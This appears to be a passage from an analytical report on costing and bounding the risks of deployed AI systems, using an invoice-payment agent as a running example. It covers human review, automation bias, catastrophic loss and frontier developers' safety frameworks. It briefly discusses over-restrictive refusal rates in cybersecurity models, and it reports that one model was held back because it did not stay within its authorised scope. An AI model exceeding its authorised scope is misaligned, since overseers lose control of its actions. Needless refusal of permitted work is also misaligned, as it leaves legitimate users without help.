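Slow release can cost more. Compared with clerks, the agent saves the company $134,000 a year in expected losses and $50,000 in running costs. If these savings are proportional to the number of invoices, a pilot on 5% of them forgoes about $175,000 a year. Waiting five and a half years for a 95% chance of seeing the rare failure would cost almost $1 million.

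Reid and colleagues found companies making a similar trade-off. The companies they consulted mostly used agents internally, where people or software could check the output, or gave customer-facing agents narrow tasks with strict limits. Narrow agents are easier to control but less able to solve unfamiliar problems. The consultations covered only some companies in mid-2026, so other industries may differ.

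In cybersecurity, limits on an AI system can prevent defenders from fixing dangerous flaws. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports the share of advanced security requests that three versions of OpenAI's technology answered in testing.

| Version | Requests answered |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.5% |
| The version for Daybreak Blue defenders | 2% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | 95% |

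A defender in the Blue tier could therefore get little more help with this work than an ordinary customer. The lost benefit may be large, since OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown Firefox flaws that Mozilla, the browser's developer, rated as high severity. OpenAI also warned that Astra's checks might interrupt long tasks that have no obvious connection to security.

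Some researchers argue that these limits help attackers, who can use freely downloadable models with the safeguards removed. Nick Mo, who runs the security company Ridge Security Technology, told Infosecurity Magazine that such models already have similar capabilities. If he is right, restricting Astra prevents little additional harm and mainly slows defenders. The limits would prevent more harm if Astra is much better than those models, because attackers would then gain a great deal from access to it. A developer could measure the gap by giving both kinds of model the same tasks.

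Developers can keep a limit but target it better, so that it interferes less with legitimate use. Anthropic claims that Fable 5.2 blocks about 55% fewer legitimate requests than its predecessor, although a fair assessment would also need to test whether it lets more harmful ones through.

### Why limits drift upward

Suppliers complain every week about payments the cap has delayed, but its benefit isn't visible until something goes wrong. After several months without an incident, a manager can easily conclude that the cap is too strict. If she raised the $50,000 daily limit by half every quarter, it would reach about $1.3 million after two years, and the three-day diversion would again cost $1.9 million.

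Months without a failure are weak evidence about rare failures. The company started out 20% confident that the yearly chance of the diversion was 8%, and 80% confident that it was 0.5%. A year without a diversion is 92% likely in the first case and 99.5% likely in the second. By Bayes' rule, after such a year the company should lower its confidence in the 8% case from 20% to about 19%, and its average estimate from 2% to 1.9%, which is too small a change to justify a noticeably higher cap.

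The same year is strong evidence about ordinary errors, because it includes more than a million payments. If the agent has made few mistakes on invoices from established suppliers, the company can reasonably relax its limits on those invoices. The company should be willing to raise a limit, since the original may have been a cautious guess, but only when its evidence concerns the failure that the limit protects against.

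Permission to use the system can be made to expire. *R-BED* suggests a maximum of 90 days for systems in its highest monitoring tier, after which somebody must approve a new authorisation. Renewal can become a formality, so the company should state in advance what would justify a higher cap on use, such as faster detection in a drill or a larger cash reserve. Faster detection limits the loss the company could suffer, and a larger reserve increases the loss it could survive. A quarter without incidents does neither, so it would not justify a higher cap.

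A company can also tighten its limits. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September because it did not stay within its authorised scope as well as the company wanted, and released a later version in November. But a company that waits for bad news before deciding how to respond may lose hours. Konrad and colleagues recommend deciding in advance what will trigger a restriction or withdrawal and who will make the decision, then measuring how long the organisation takes to act. The invoice company can add that time to the time it takes to notice the problem, and use the total as the number of hours in its loss bound.

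## When a human fallback is worth its cost, and when it fails

The limits on the invoice agent still require a clerk to handle the payments the bank holds back and someone to notice and stop a diversion. A *human fallback* is a person or manual process that can check, override or replace the system. It can take three forms.

| Arrangement | What people do | At the invoice company |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Approve each action before it happens | A clerk releases every payment |
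| Escalation | Handle only the cases the system passes on | A clerk checks payments the agent is unsure about |
| Manual replacement | Do the work while the system is off | Clerks pay invoices by hand |

Approval takes the most staff time, because a person has to review every case. Escalation takes much less, because people review only the cases the system flags as doubtful, but it misses any error the system doesn't flag. Manual replacement, where staff take over the work themselves, is rarely needed, so a company may not notice that its staff can no longer do the job.

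Srivastava and Sah place human approval of a system's decisions halfway between a person deciding and the system deciding. They also score how easily people can override the system and how quickly they notice a failure, and take the worst of the three scores as the system's level of automation. By that standard, a payment system is still highly automated if a clerk approves every payment but learns of mistakes a month later.

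### When a review pays for itself

Without a review, the expected loss on an invoice is the chance of an error times the loss the error would cause. With a review, the company pays for the clerk's time and still loses money on the errors the clerk misses. The review is therefore worth its cost if

*P(error) × loss × share of errors the reviewer catches > cost of the review*

Suppose a review costs $4, the clerk catches 80% of errors, and the company permanently loses 20% of the money when an error gets through.

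| Invoice | Average loss from an uncaught error | Review if the chance of error is above |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $200 | 2.5% |
| $25,000 | $5,000 | 0.1% |
| $50,000 | $10,000 | 0.05% |

The agent makes ordinary errors on 0.1% of payments. If the company knew nothing more about an invoice than its amount, it should review only those above $25,000. Having clerks approve all 3,000 payments a day would cost about $4.4 million a year and prevent about $175,000 of ordinary losses. Even if the clerks also stopped every three-day diversion, the total saving would be only $265,000.

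The invoice rule extends one that C. K. Chow devised for machines that read printed characters. *Robust Hypothesis Testing with Abstention* (2025) cites his 1957 and 1970 papers. Under Chow's rule, a machine should decline to classify a case when its chance of being wrong exceeds the cost of declining divided by the cost of an error. If declining costs a fifth as much as an error, the machine should classify a case only when it is more than 80% sure. The invoice rule lets the loss vary from case to case and allows for a reviewer who misses some errors.

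Reviewers also block some correct payments. If the clerk blocks 2% of correct payments and each delay incurs a $15 late fee, the threshold for a $1,000 invoice rises from 2.5% to about 2.7%.

Abbas and colleagues list alternatives to sending a doubtful case to a person, such as asking for missing information, calling a more capable model or using a program with fixed rules. A better model can also be worth a higher price because it escalates fewer cases. If the agent passes 3% of invoices to a clerk at $4 each, escalation costs 12 cents per invoice. A model that passed only 1% to the clerk would save 8 cents, so it would be worth an extra 5 cents per invoice even if it made as many errors.

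### Knowing which cases to pass on

The rule requires an error probability for each invoice. According to *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018), Chow's rule is optimal only if the exact probabilities are known, which is impossible in practice. But according to *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), the decision depends only on which side of the threshold a case falls, so it doesn't require exact probabilities. For a $1,000 invoice, neither a 0.1% nor a 1% chance of error justifies a review, so it makes no difference which is correct.

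Language models don't reliably supply even this much. A model's confidence is *calibrated* if its stated chances of error match its actual error rates, so that about 2% of the answers it gives a 2% chance of error are wrong. Abbas and colleagues cite Xiong and colleagues (2024), who found that the confidence a model expresses is not automatically calibrated, and Leng and colleagues (2025), who found that training a model on human preferences can make it express too much confidence.

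A more promising method, *semantic entropy*, measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning when it is asked the same question several times. Farquhar and colleagues showed in 2024 that this helps a system decline questions for which it is likely to invent answers. It is less likely to help with an error the model makes every time, since an agent that accepts a forged email on all ten attempts will look certain.

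These studies are older than today's leading models, so the company should measure how well its own agent's confidence predicts errors. Suppose each invoice is for $1,000 and the agent makes three errors a day.

| Invoices passed to the clerk each day | Errors among them | Chance of error | Cost of review | Loss prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 chosen at random | 0.03 | 0.1% | $120 | $5 |
| The 30 the agent is least sure about | 1.5 | 5% | $120 | $240 |
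| The 150 the agent is least sure about | 1.8 | 1.2% | $600 | $288 |

Escalating invoices to a clerk is worthwhile when a signal picks out the 1% that contain half of the errors. Sending the clerk five times as many would cost more than it saved, because the extra 120 invoices would contain only 0.3 errors on average.

The signal must be more reliable for large invoices. To let a group of $1,000 invoices through unreviewed, the company must show that their error rate is below 2.5%, which takes 119 audited invoices without an error. For $50,000 invoices, the rate must be below 0.05%, which takes about 6,000. Few companies have that many large invoices to audit, so it is simpler to review all of them at $4 each.

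### How well people check

The 80% catch rate is also an assumption, and experiments with doctors suggest it could be much too high. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, researchers gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose in 75 minutes. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically, and they could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. For a randomly chosen half of them, the advice on three of the cases contained deliberate errors.

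Doctors who received only correct advice averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received some flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval, 8.3 to 19.7). According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants consulted the chatbot.

The 14-point gap is an average over all six cases, but the advice was wrong in only three. If the whole gap came from those three, scores on them were about 28 points lower. But the other group had correct advice on every case, so part of the gap may come from doctors missing out on good advice rather than being misled by bad advice. A third group with no AI would have separated the two effects.

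*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation despite evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

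| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The AI product was simulated, and the review warns against applying the figures directly to practice, but they do show that expertise alone is a poor defence. If the invoice clerk caught 45% of the agent's errors instead of 80%, a $1,000 invoice would be worth reviewing only if its chance of error were above 4.4%. With a catch rate of 20%, that threshold would rise to 10%.

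Better information can help reviewers. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors with AI training diagnosed six cases using advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained deliberate errors in three of them. Half of the doctors also saw the chatbot's general accuracy on a benchmark and a red, amber or green light for each case, based on ratings from three models. This half scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others, though the confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 13.9. The trial tested the two aids together, so we can't tell which one helped. The traffic light would also wrongly reassure doctors if all three models made the same mistake.

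### More output, thinner review

Experiments give reviewers a fixed number of cases, but a company's reviewers may have to keep up with a system that produces more every month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company that told its engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The study covers 196,212 pull requests (proposed code changes that colleagues normally review) made by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026.

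By the end of that period, there were 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer's load had roughly doubled.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| An automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month both before and after the change, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. Almost all of the extra reviews were therefore approvals that showed no sign of scrutiny.

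The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. He et al. interpret this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they note that the reversal rate misses undetected defects and outages. Perhaps automated review caught what people used to catch, people had never caught much, or the defects had not yet come to light. The study can't show which explanation is right, because it covers one company that was unusually keen on AI and didn't test the reviewers with known errors.

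A quicker, less thorough review isn't necessarily a bad decision. If the invoice clerk spent half as long on each payment, at a cost of $2, and still caught 50% of errors, a $1,000 invoice would be worth reviewing if its chance of error were above 2%, a lower threshold than for the $4 review. But the clerk would miss half of the errors instead of a fifth, so if the company still assumed that review caught 80% of them, it would understate its remaining losses on reviewed invoices by a factor of 2.5.

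### Skills that fade

People who rely on a system may also get worse at working without it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. In examinations carried out without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth 28.4% of the time in the three months before the centres introduced it, and 22.4% of the time in the three months after.

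The study was observational, so the doctors may have found fewer growths for another reason, such as a different mix of patients or a heavier workload. Still, the possibility that they lost skill matters for any company that counts on its staff to take over. After a year of watching the agent, the invoice company's clerks might still remember how to pay an invoice but forget which suppliers' invoices usually contain mistakes.

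A more immediate problem is that the company may have too few people to do the agent's work. Suppose it has kept three clerks, each able to pay 100 invoices a day by hand, and must switch the agent off for five days. The clerks can pay 1,500 of the 15,000 invoices that fall due. Late fees of $15 each on the rest would total about $200,000, and some small suppliers might not survive the wait. Managers would also be under pressure to switch the agent back on before anyone had found the fault.

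Employing another 27 clerks in case this happens would make no sense. The company could instead list the suppliers who most need prompt payment and have the clerks pay them first. For established suppliers with steady bills, it could repeat last month's payment to the account the bank already has on record and correct the amount later. To stay in practice, the clerks could pay 50 invoices a month by hand, which would cost about $9,000 a year at $15 per invoice.

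### When every case needs help at once

A company usually sizes its escalation team for an ordinary day. If the invoice agent refers 30 payments a day to a clerk who can check 100, the clerk has plenty of time. But in a common-cause failure, the clerk may face thousands of cases at once. During the three-day diversion, the cap on changed accounts would leave the clerk with about 8,850 blocked payments, which take nearly three months to check.

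*R-BED* breaks a fallback's success into three probabilities: that somebody detects the failure, intervenes in time and then contains it. Even if these are 90%, 80% and 80%, the fallback stops only 58% of failures. If the clerk can reach only 100 of 3,000 cases on the day they arrive, the chance of intervening in time drops to about 3%, and the fallback stops only about 2% of failures. A fallback can therefore reduce the expected loss while leaving the stressed loss almost unchanged. *R-BED* requires the stress scenarios for high-consequence systems to include a failure of the monitoring itself.

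The clerk can still be useful in such a failure, but needs the authority to stop the agent immediately. If the first ten payments in the queue all go to unfamiliar accounts, the clerk doesn't need to check the other 2,990 before doing so. The company could also have the agent stop automatically when it passes more than 100 cases to the clerk in a day.

Stopping is fairly safe for an agent that pays invoices, at least for a few hours, but it is less safe for a car, as Waymo discovered during a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025. Waymo's *autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its driverless taxis treat a traffic light without power as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation before they proceed. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. So many cars requested confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and some of the resulting delays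 added to congestion on already overwhelmed streets.

The 7,000 crossings show that the cars could usually deal with a dark signal, but not how many cars waited for an answer or for how long. Stanford CIS observed that some of the taxis blocked others, so clearing the streets could require moving particular cars first. That may be difficult for a remote team that handles each car separately.

Waymo had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages, according to Autonomous Vehicle International. That was little evidence that they would work in a large outage with a bigger fleet. As the blackout continued, Waymo told its cars to pull over and returned them to their depots in waves, Smart Cities Dive reports. This second fallback didn't require anyone to approve each crossing.

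Waymo then began updating its cars to recognise a wide power cut and cross dark signals more decisively. That reduces demand on the fallback but removes some of the checks. Whether the change makes the cars safer overall depends on how often those checks had prevented a mistake. The invoice company would face the same trade-off if it let the agent approve more payments alone to clear its queue.

### Blame without control

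Even if reviewers miss many failures, a company may have a reason to employ them, because they can take the blame. In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, Htin calls such a person a "liability sponge", who absorbs the consequences of a failure without being able to prevent it. He also uses the term *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that takes the force of a crash.

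Htin's main example is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, after its software failed to classify her correctly. The safety driver had been streaming a television show. Uber reached a civil settlement with the victim's family, while the driver was charged with negligent homicide. Htin argues that the driver's distraction was a predictable result of the job, since people who passively watch a reliable system gradually stop noticing problems, an effect psychologists call *vigilance decrement*.

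Social workers who use predictive software can be blamed either way. If they override it and a child is hurt, critics will say they ignored the data. If they follow it and it discriminates, they are responsible for enforcing its bias.

Htin applies the Hand formula to a hospital that buys an AI tool because the tool can detect patterns in scans that doctors can't see. Doctors can't verify findings based on those patterns, so the burden of verifying them is effectively infinite, and the formula can't determine what a reasonable doctor should have done. A law that requires such a review doesn't protect the patient, and it treats the doctor's ordinary human limits as a breach of duty.

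The argument is strongest where the reviewer has no independent way to check. It is weaker for the invoice clerk, who can call a supplier to confirm new bank details. Blame can also do some good, as in De Chiara and colleagues' model, where liability leads a doctor to check the AI system's reports when checking is worthwhile. But a penalty can't make reviewers catch errors they have no way to detect.

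Htin would require deployers to design the reviewer's job around what people can do. He suggests, among other things, making reviewers commit to a judgment before they see the system's answer. For example, the clerk could enter a supplier's bank details from a confirmed source before seeing what the agent entered. Suppose this raised the cost of a review from $4 to $7 and the share of errors caught from 45% to 95%. A $1,000 invoice would then be worth reviewing above a 3.7% chance of error instead of 4.4%, so the more expensive review would be better value.

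He would also have courts treat a developer's compliance with a recognised standard as initial evidence of reasonable care. This could recreate the problem he describes, because a company can have all the right documents and a reviewer who catches nothing.

### Testing the reviewer with planted errors

*R-BED* gives a company no credit for human oversight until somebody has tested that oversight with planted errors at a realistic workload. The test covers more than the share of errors the reviewer catches.

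| What the test measures | What would count against the reviewer |
|---|---|
| Detection | Too few of the planted errors caught |
| Automation bias | Too many approvals of recommendations known to be wrong |
| False intervention | Too many correct actions blocked |
| Time and workload | Very quick decisions, nearly all of them approvals |
| Speed of escalation | Help that arrives after the harm has begun |
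| Authority | No power to block or reverse the action |

A human fallback fails if the reviewer can't block or reverse the system's action. When a system's mistakes could have serious consequences, the team that runs it can't rely on its own test of its reviewers.

*R-BED* uses the lower confidence limit of each result, so the invoice clerk has to catch more than 80% of the planted errors to support a claim of 80%. If the clerk catches 40 of 50, the company can claim only about 68% with 95% confidence. Catching 45 of 50 would just support the 80% claim, as would catching 14 of 14.

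The planted errors should be about as rare as real ones. Half of the cases in the doctors' trials had flawed advice, but a clerk who knew that half of the payments were wrong would check them much more closely than usual. If the clerk normally sees 30 escalated payments a day with one or two real errors, the company could add one planted error each working day and have 50 in about ten weeks. The bank would have to know which payments were planted so that it didn't send the money when the clerk missed one.

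Such tests are expensive, and *R-BED* acknowledges that people can game them. A manager who wants the clerk to pass could hint at what to look for, or schedule the test in a quiet week. The company should also test the clerk with several hundred suspicious payments in one morning, to see whether the clerk recognises that they share a cause and stops the agent, or just works through the queue.

Nobody has shown that planted-error tests predict how well reviewers contain real failures. The tests are still better evidence than an approval log, which looks the same whether the clerk read every payment carefully or read none of them.

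## Catastrophic harm and harm without a price

Because expected loss is an average, a system can score well on it even when a careful organisation should reject that system. A single loss could be large enough to end the organisation, past losses could give a misleading average, or the harm could be one that people refuse to trade for money.

### When one loss ends the company

Suppose the invoice company has $3 million in reserve and runs its agent without the cap on changed accounts. The agent still looks better than clerks on average, because it saves $184,000 a year in losses and running costs. But the three-day diversion would cost $4.5 million, and the company would not survive it. If the diversion has a 2% chance of happening each year, the chance of at least one in 20 years is 1 − 0.98^20, or 33%.

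If 100 identical companies used the agent for 20 years, about 33 would fail, and the savings of the other 67 would not help the ones that failed. A more extreme bet shows how much an average can differ from the usual outcome. Suppose a company bets everything it owns on a coin toss each year, and a win multiplies its money by 2.2 while a loss leaves it with nothing. Its expected wealth grows by 10% a year, but after ten years only 1 such company in 1,024 would still exist. That company would have 2,656 times the money it started with, and its wealth would account for the whole average.

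Part of the problem is that the $4.5 million leaves out the cost of closing the company. If the business is worth $20 million to its owners, staff and customers, a 2% annual chance of losing it adds an expected loss of $400,000 a year, more than twice what the agent saves. Expected loss gives the right answer once this cost is included.

Even after the correction, a company can sensibly pay more for insurance than the expected payout if the policy would save it from ruin. A policy that paid $2 million after a diversion would have an expected payout of $40,000 a year and might cost $60,000, so the company would lose an average of $20,000 a year by buying it. But the policy would reduce the company's loss from a diversion to $2.5 million, which it could survive if it were able to borrow the money the banks were still recovering.

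It is hard to verify that ruin is unlikely enough. To keep the 20-year chance below 1%, the company would need a yearly chance of about 1 in 2,000, and showing this from experience would take roughly 6,000 years without a diversion. Limiting the loss is easier. If the bank's $50,000 daily cap works, a diversion costs $75,000. The company should therefore first rule out any arrangement whose stressed loss it could not survive, then use expected loss to choose among the rest.

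### When past losses mislead

The average cost of the 100 incidents a company has recorded could be a poor guide to the cost of the next 100. This could happen if, for example, incidents became ten times rarer with each tenfold increase in cost, up to a maximum of $1 billion.

| Cost of the incident | Share of incidents | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 90% | $900 |
| $10,000 | 9% | $900 |
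| $100,000 | 0.9% | $900 |
| $1 million | 0.09% | $900 |
| $10 million | 0.009% | $900 |
| $100 million | 0.0009% | $900 |
| $1 billion | 0.0001% | $1,000 |

The true average is $6,400. A typical record of 100 incidents would contain about 90 that cost $1,000, nine that cost $10,000 and one that cost $100,000, for an average of $2,800. Nine out of ten records of that length would contain no loss as large as $1 million. The true average also depends on the largest possible loss. If losses could reach $1 trillion, it would be $9,100, and the company's records would look almost the same.

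Statisticians call a distribution like this *heavy-tailed*, because very large losses are common enough to dominate the average. If each tenfold increase in cost instead made an incident 100 times rarer, the true average would be about $1,100 and a typical record of 100 incidents would average $1,090, so the company could rely on its records.

Nobody has enough data to know which pattern AI failures follow. One reason to suspect a heavy tail is that a single flaw can affect every copy of a system at once. Knight Capital's loss in 2012 was about sixty times its loss from a similar mistake the year before. *R-BED* requires an organisation to disclose heavy tails when it reports an expected loss, but the disclosure warns the reader without correcting the figure.

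Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, call inferring future risks only from past experience the "Lucretius problem". They propose that one group write detailed stories of disasters that have never happened, and that a separate group of insurance underwriters estimate the probability and cost of each. American insurers already do something similar for terrorism. In a 2024 exercise, the government asked them to estimate their losses if a car bomb spread radioactive caesium over part of Atlanta, specifying the street corner, the amount of explosive and the direction of the wind.

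Such detail makes the damage easier to estimate, but its probability remains a judgment, and the underwriters can price only the scenarios they receive. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot remove this uncertainty, but they expect it to reduce both exaggerated fears and complacency.

Limiting the loss helps here too. If something outside the system capped the loss from every incident in the table at $1 million, the average would fall to $3,700, much closer to the $2,800 in the company's records.

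### Putting a price on life and privacy

Some harms are hard to include in an expected loss even when their probability is known. Suppose an AI system that decides which emergency patients to treat first would save a hospital $6 million a year but cause one extra death every five years. American regulators value a life at roughly $10 million, so the expected harm is $2 million a year. That is less than the savings, so by this calculation the system is worth using.

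The $10 million is a *value of a statistical life*, which economists derive from what people pay, or accept in wages, for small changes in risk. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average. The figure does not mean that anyone would agree to die for that sum.

The best argument for using such a price is that every safety budget implies one. Suppose the hospital spends $20 million to prevent one death in surgery but refuses to spend $500,000 to prevent one in its emergency department. If it could prevent more deaths at the lower price, $20 million would save 40 people. A hospital that never states a price may not notice the inconsistency. Leaving deaths out of the calculation would be worse, because it would value them at zero.

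The argument against is that the people who bear the risk may not be the ones who gain. A worker who takes a dangerous job receives higher pay for it, whereas the hospital's patients would receive none of the $6 million unless the hospital spent it on their care. They may not know the system exists. Richer people also pay more to avoid risk, so a price based on each person's own spending would make it cheaper to endanger the poor. Regulators avoid this by using one average for everyone, which is itself a moral decision.

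Privacy and other rights are even harder to price. A patient might share her psychiatric record with a researcher for $50 but refuse $50,000 to let her employer read it. The harm depends on her consent as well as on the information, so no single price fits both cases.

Putting a price on harm to people is easiest to defend when an organisation is comparing ways of making people safer, because the money goes to safety either way. It is hardest to defend when a company uses the price to justify endangering people for its own profit. *R-BED* measures each such harm in its own terms, such as the probability that an error causes at least a serious injury, instead of converting it into money. It does not allow an organisation to break an absolute prohibition for a business benefit.

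### A limit that no benefit can buy off

Abbas and colleagues combine the two approaches in RADE, their November 2026 formula for the net value of a system. Harms with a defensible price enter the sum:

*net value = usefulness − λ × (running costs + probability × cost of each priced harm)*

Here λ converts money into the units used for usefulness, and equals 1 if both are in dollars. Abbas and colleagues describe a severe harm without a defensible price as "a budget to respect, not a cost to trade", so it stays outside the sum and its probability must not exceed a fixed maximum.

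Suppose a clinic is choosing between three versions of an assistant that answers patients' questions. The severe harm is showing one patient's psychiatric record to another, and the clinic has set the maximum acceptable rate at 1 in 100,000 requests.

| | Version A | Version B | Version C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness per request | $5.00 | $4.00 | $3.00 |
| Running costs and priced harms | $1.00 | $1.50 | $1.80 |
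| Net value | $4.00 | $2.50 | $1.20 |
| Chance of the severe harm | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| Within the limit? | No | Yes | Yes |

Version A has the highest net value, but the clinic can't use it. The clinic chooses B over C because RADE doesn't count reducing a severe harm below its limit as a benefit. The clinic could correct this by also requiring any further reduction that is reasonably practicable, as British safety law does.

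A limit per request can still permit a lot of harm. With a limit of 1 exposed record per 100,000 requests, an assistant that answered 2 million requests a year could expose 20 records a year on average and still meet the limit, so the clinic also needs a yearly limit.

The average chance of harm can also be low even when one group faces a much higher chance. If the chance were 1 in 10,000 for the 5% of patients who wrote in a minority language and 1 in 200,000 for everyone else, the overall chance would be just under 1 in 100,000. Abbas and colleagues therefore require the limit to hold for each affected group. They also apply a limit by default to harm that falls on people who did not accept the risk.

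Showing that a system is within its limit can be expensive. The clinic would need about 300,000 trials without a failure to support a failure rate below 1 in 100,000 with 95% confidence. It might do better to deny the assistant access to psychiatric records. That would remove this route to the harm, and the only loss would be that the assistant could no longer answer questions about those records.

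### Fixed tolerances in aviation and nuclear power

Regulators in other dangerous industries have used numerical limits for decades. American and European certification guidance for large airliners sets lower probability limits for more serious equipment failures.

| Effect of the failure | Tolerated average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|
| Major, such as much more work for the crew | 1 in 100,000 |
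| Hazardous, such as death or serious injury to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic, usually the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

The last figure came from a rough calculation. Older aircraft had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of onboard systems caused about a tenth of them, or one per 10 million hours. Regulators assumed that an aircraft might have 100 possible catastrophic failures, which left each a limit of one per billion hours. They also require that no single failure cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is.

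Aviation engineers do not normally apply these probabilities to software mistakes, because they have no accepted way of estimating how many remain. The industry instead requires more rigorous development and testing for software whose failure would be more serious. The same difficulty applies to AI, and there is also the problem that nobody writes a trained model's behaviour line by line.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a benchmark of 1 in 10,000 a year for serious damage to a nuclear reactor's core, and 1 in 100,000 a year for a large early release of radioactive material. Worldwide, at least five large power reactors have suffered core meltdowns in roughly 20,000 reactor-years of operation, or about one every 4,000 reactor-years. Three of the five were at Fukushima, where a single tsunami disabled the safeguards of several reactors. Many of the world's reactors were built to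 other countries' standards, so this record does not directly test the American benchmark, but it shows how a common cause can damage several reactors even when the calculated risk for each one looks low.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive generally regards a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 a year as intolerable for a member of the public, and a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between the two, a company must still do what is reasonably practicable to reduce the risk, so staying below the upper limit is not enough.

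### What frontier developers commit to

Developers of the most capable AI models have borrowed the idea of a threshold, but their thresholds mostly describe what a model can do. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes the developers' safety policies as ways to keep risk at an "acceptable level", though in practice each developer largely decides what is acceptable.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels of dangerous capability. A model at the "High" level needs strong safeguards before release, and one at the "Critical" level also needs them during development. OpenAI put Astra at the Critical level for cybersecurity. This rating is evidence of how much damage Astra could do, but not of how likely anyone is to do it. That likelihood depends partly on who has access, so the same model would be more dangerous with 100 million users than with 20 approved ones.

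OpenAI's newer *Frontier Governance Framework* comes closer to an expected-loss calculation. It covers risks that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. OpenAI estimates the severity and probability of harm from cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. It uses test results and a "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence" to decide whether to treat a model as having reached a capability threshold. To decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it reviews the risk tiers and safeguards and adds a safety margin. The rules for these decisions set no maximum probability of harm.

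The safety margin does have some effect. OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it had no direct evidence that they had but could not rule it out. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, as British law does, but the developer also judges whether it has met that burden.

When OpenAI (2026) published the new framework in May, it said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach, but by August it was rewriting that older document. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that most of the Preparedness Framework dates from 2023, when many of its concerns were theoretical.

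Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also began with capability thresholds. For example, a model that could significantly help someone with basic technical training make a biological weapon required stronger security and stricter controls on its use. The version that took effect in February 2026 relies more on published risk reports and dropped a promise to pause development whenever safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic argues that its commitment to safe scaling has not changed, according to Axios.

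The conclusions of such reports can be hard to compare with a numerical limit. In the talk *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Anthropic's Sam Bowman says that reviewers disagreed with some details of the company's first report but agreed that it had shown the risk was "very low". One reader might take "very low" to mean 1 in 100 and another 1 in a million.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign it agree to define measurable risk tiers, usually based on capabilities, and to proceed only if they judge the risks acceptable. They must estimate the probability and severity of harm, but they may do so in words rather than numbers.

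| Document | What triggers stricter treatment | What allows the company to proceed | Maximum probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparedness Framework | High or Critical capability | Safeguards that the company judges sufficient | None |
| Frontier Governance Framework | A higher risk tier | Acceptable remaining risk, with a safety margin | None |
| Responsible Scaling Policy | Dangerous capabilities | The company's own assessment of risk and safeguards | None |
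| EU code of practice | Tiers the company defines | Acceptable risk by the company's own criteria | None |
| Airliner certification | The severity of each failure | Analysis and tests that the regulator accepts | 1 in a billion per flight hour for each catastrophic failure |

The numbers are missing for a good reason. Aircraft makers know how often many components fail, but an AI developer has little evidence about how often a new model would contribute to a catastrophe. A limit of 1 in a million a year would be meaningless if no test could distinguish that risk from 1 in 1,000.

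The drawback is that nobody can add up the risks. If ten developers each accepted a 1% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, and the chances were independent, the probability of at least one catastrophe within ten years would be 63%, even though each company could honestly describe its own risk as low. OpenAI has since called for industry-wide thresholds, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary, but the proposal leaves open what they should be.

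### Safety cases before training

A *safety case* is a way to judge a risk without a reliable overall probability. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a report that uses evidence to argue that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Aviation and nuclear power already use such reports. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) similarly describes the aim as showing that a system is "acceptably safe" in a given context, so somebody must still decide what is acceptable.

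For the invoice agent, the main claim might be that no diversion can cost more than $75,000 over three days. The argument would be that the bank enforces a daily cap, recognises changed accounts without using the company's supplier file, and will recover half the money. The evidence would include tests of the cap and records of past recoveries. A reviewer could then challenge one step, such as whether the bank could realistically recover half the money from a thief.

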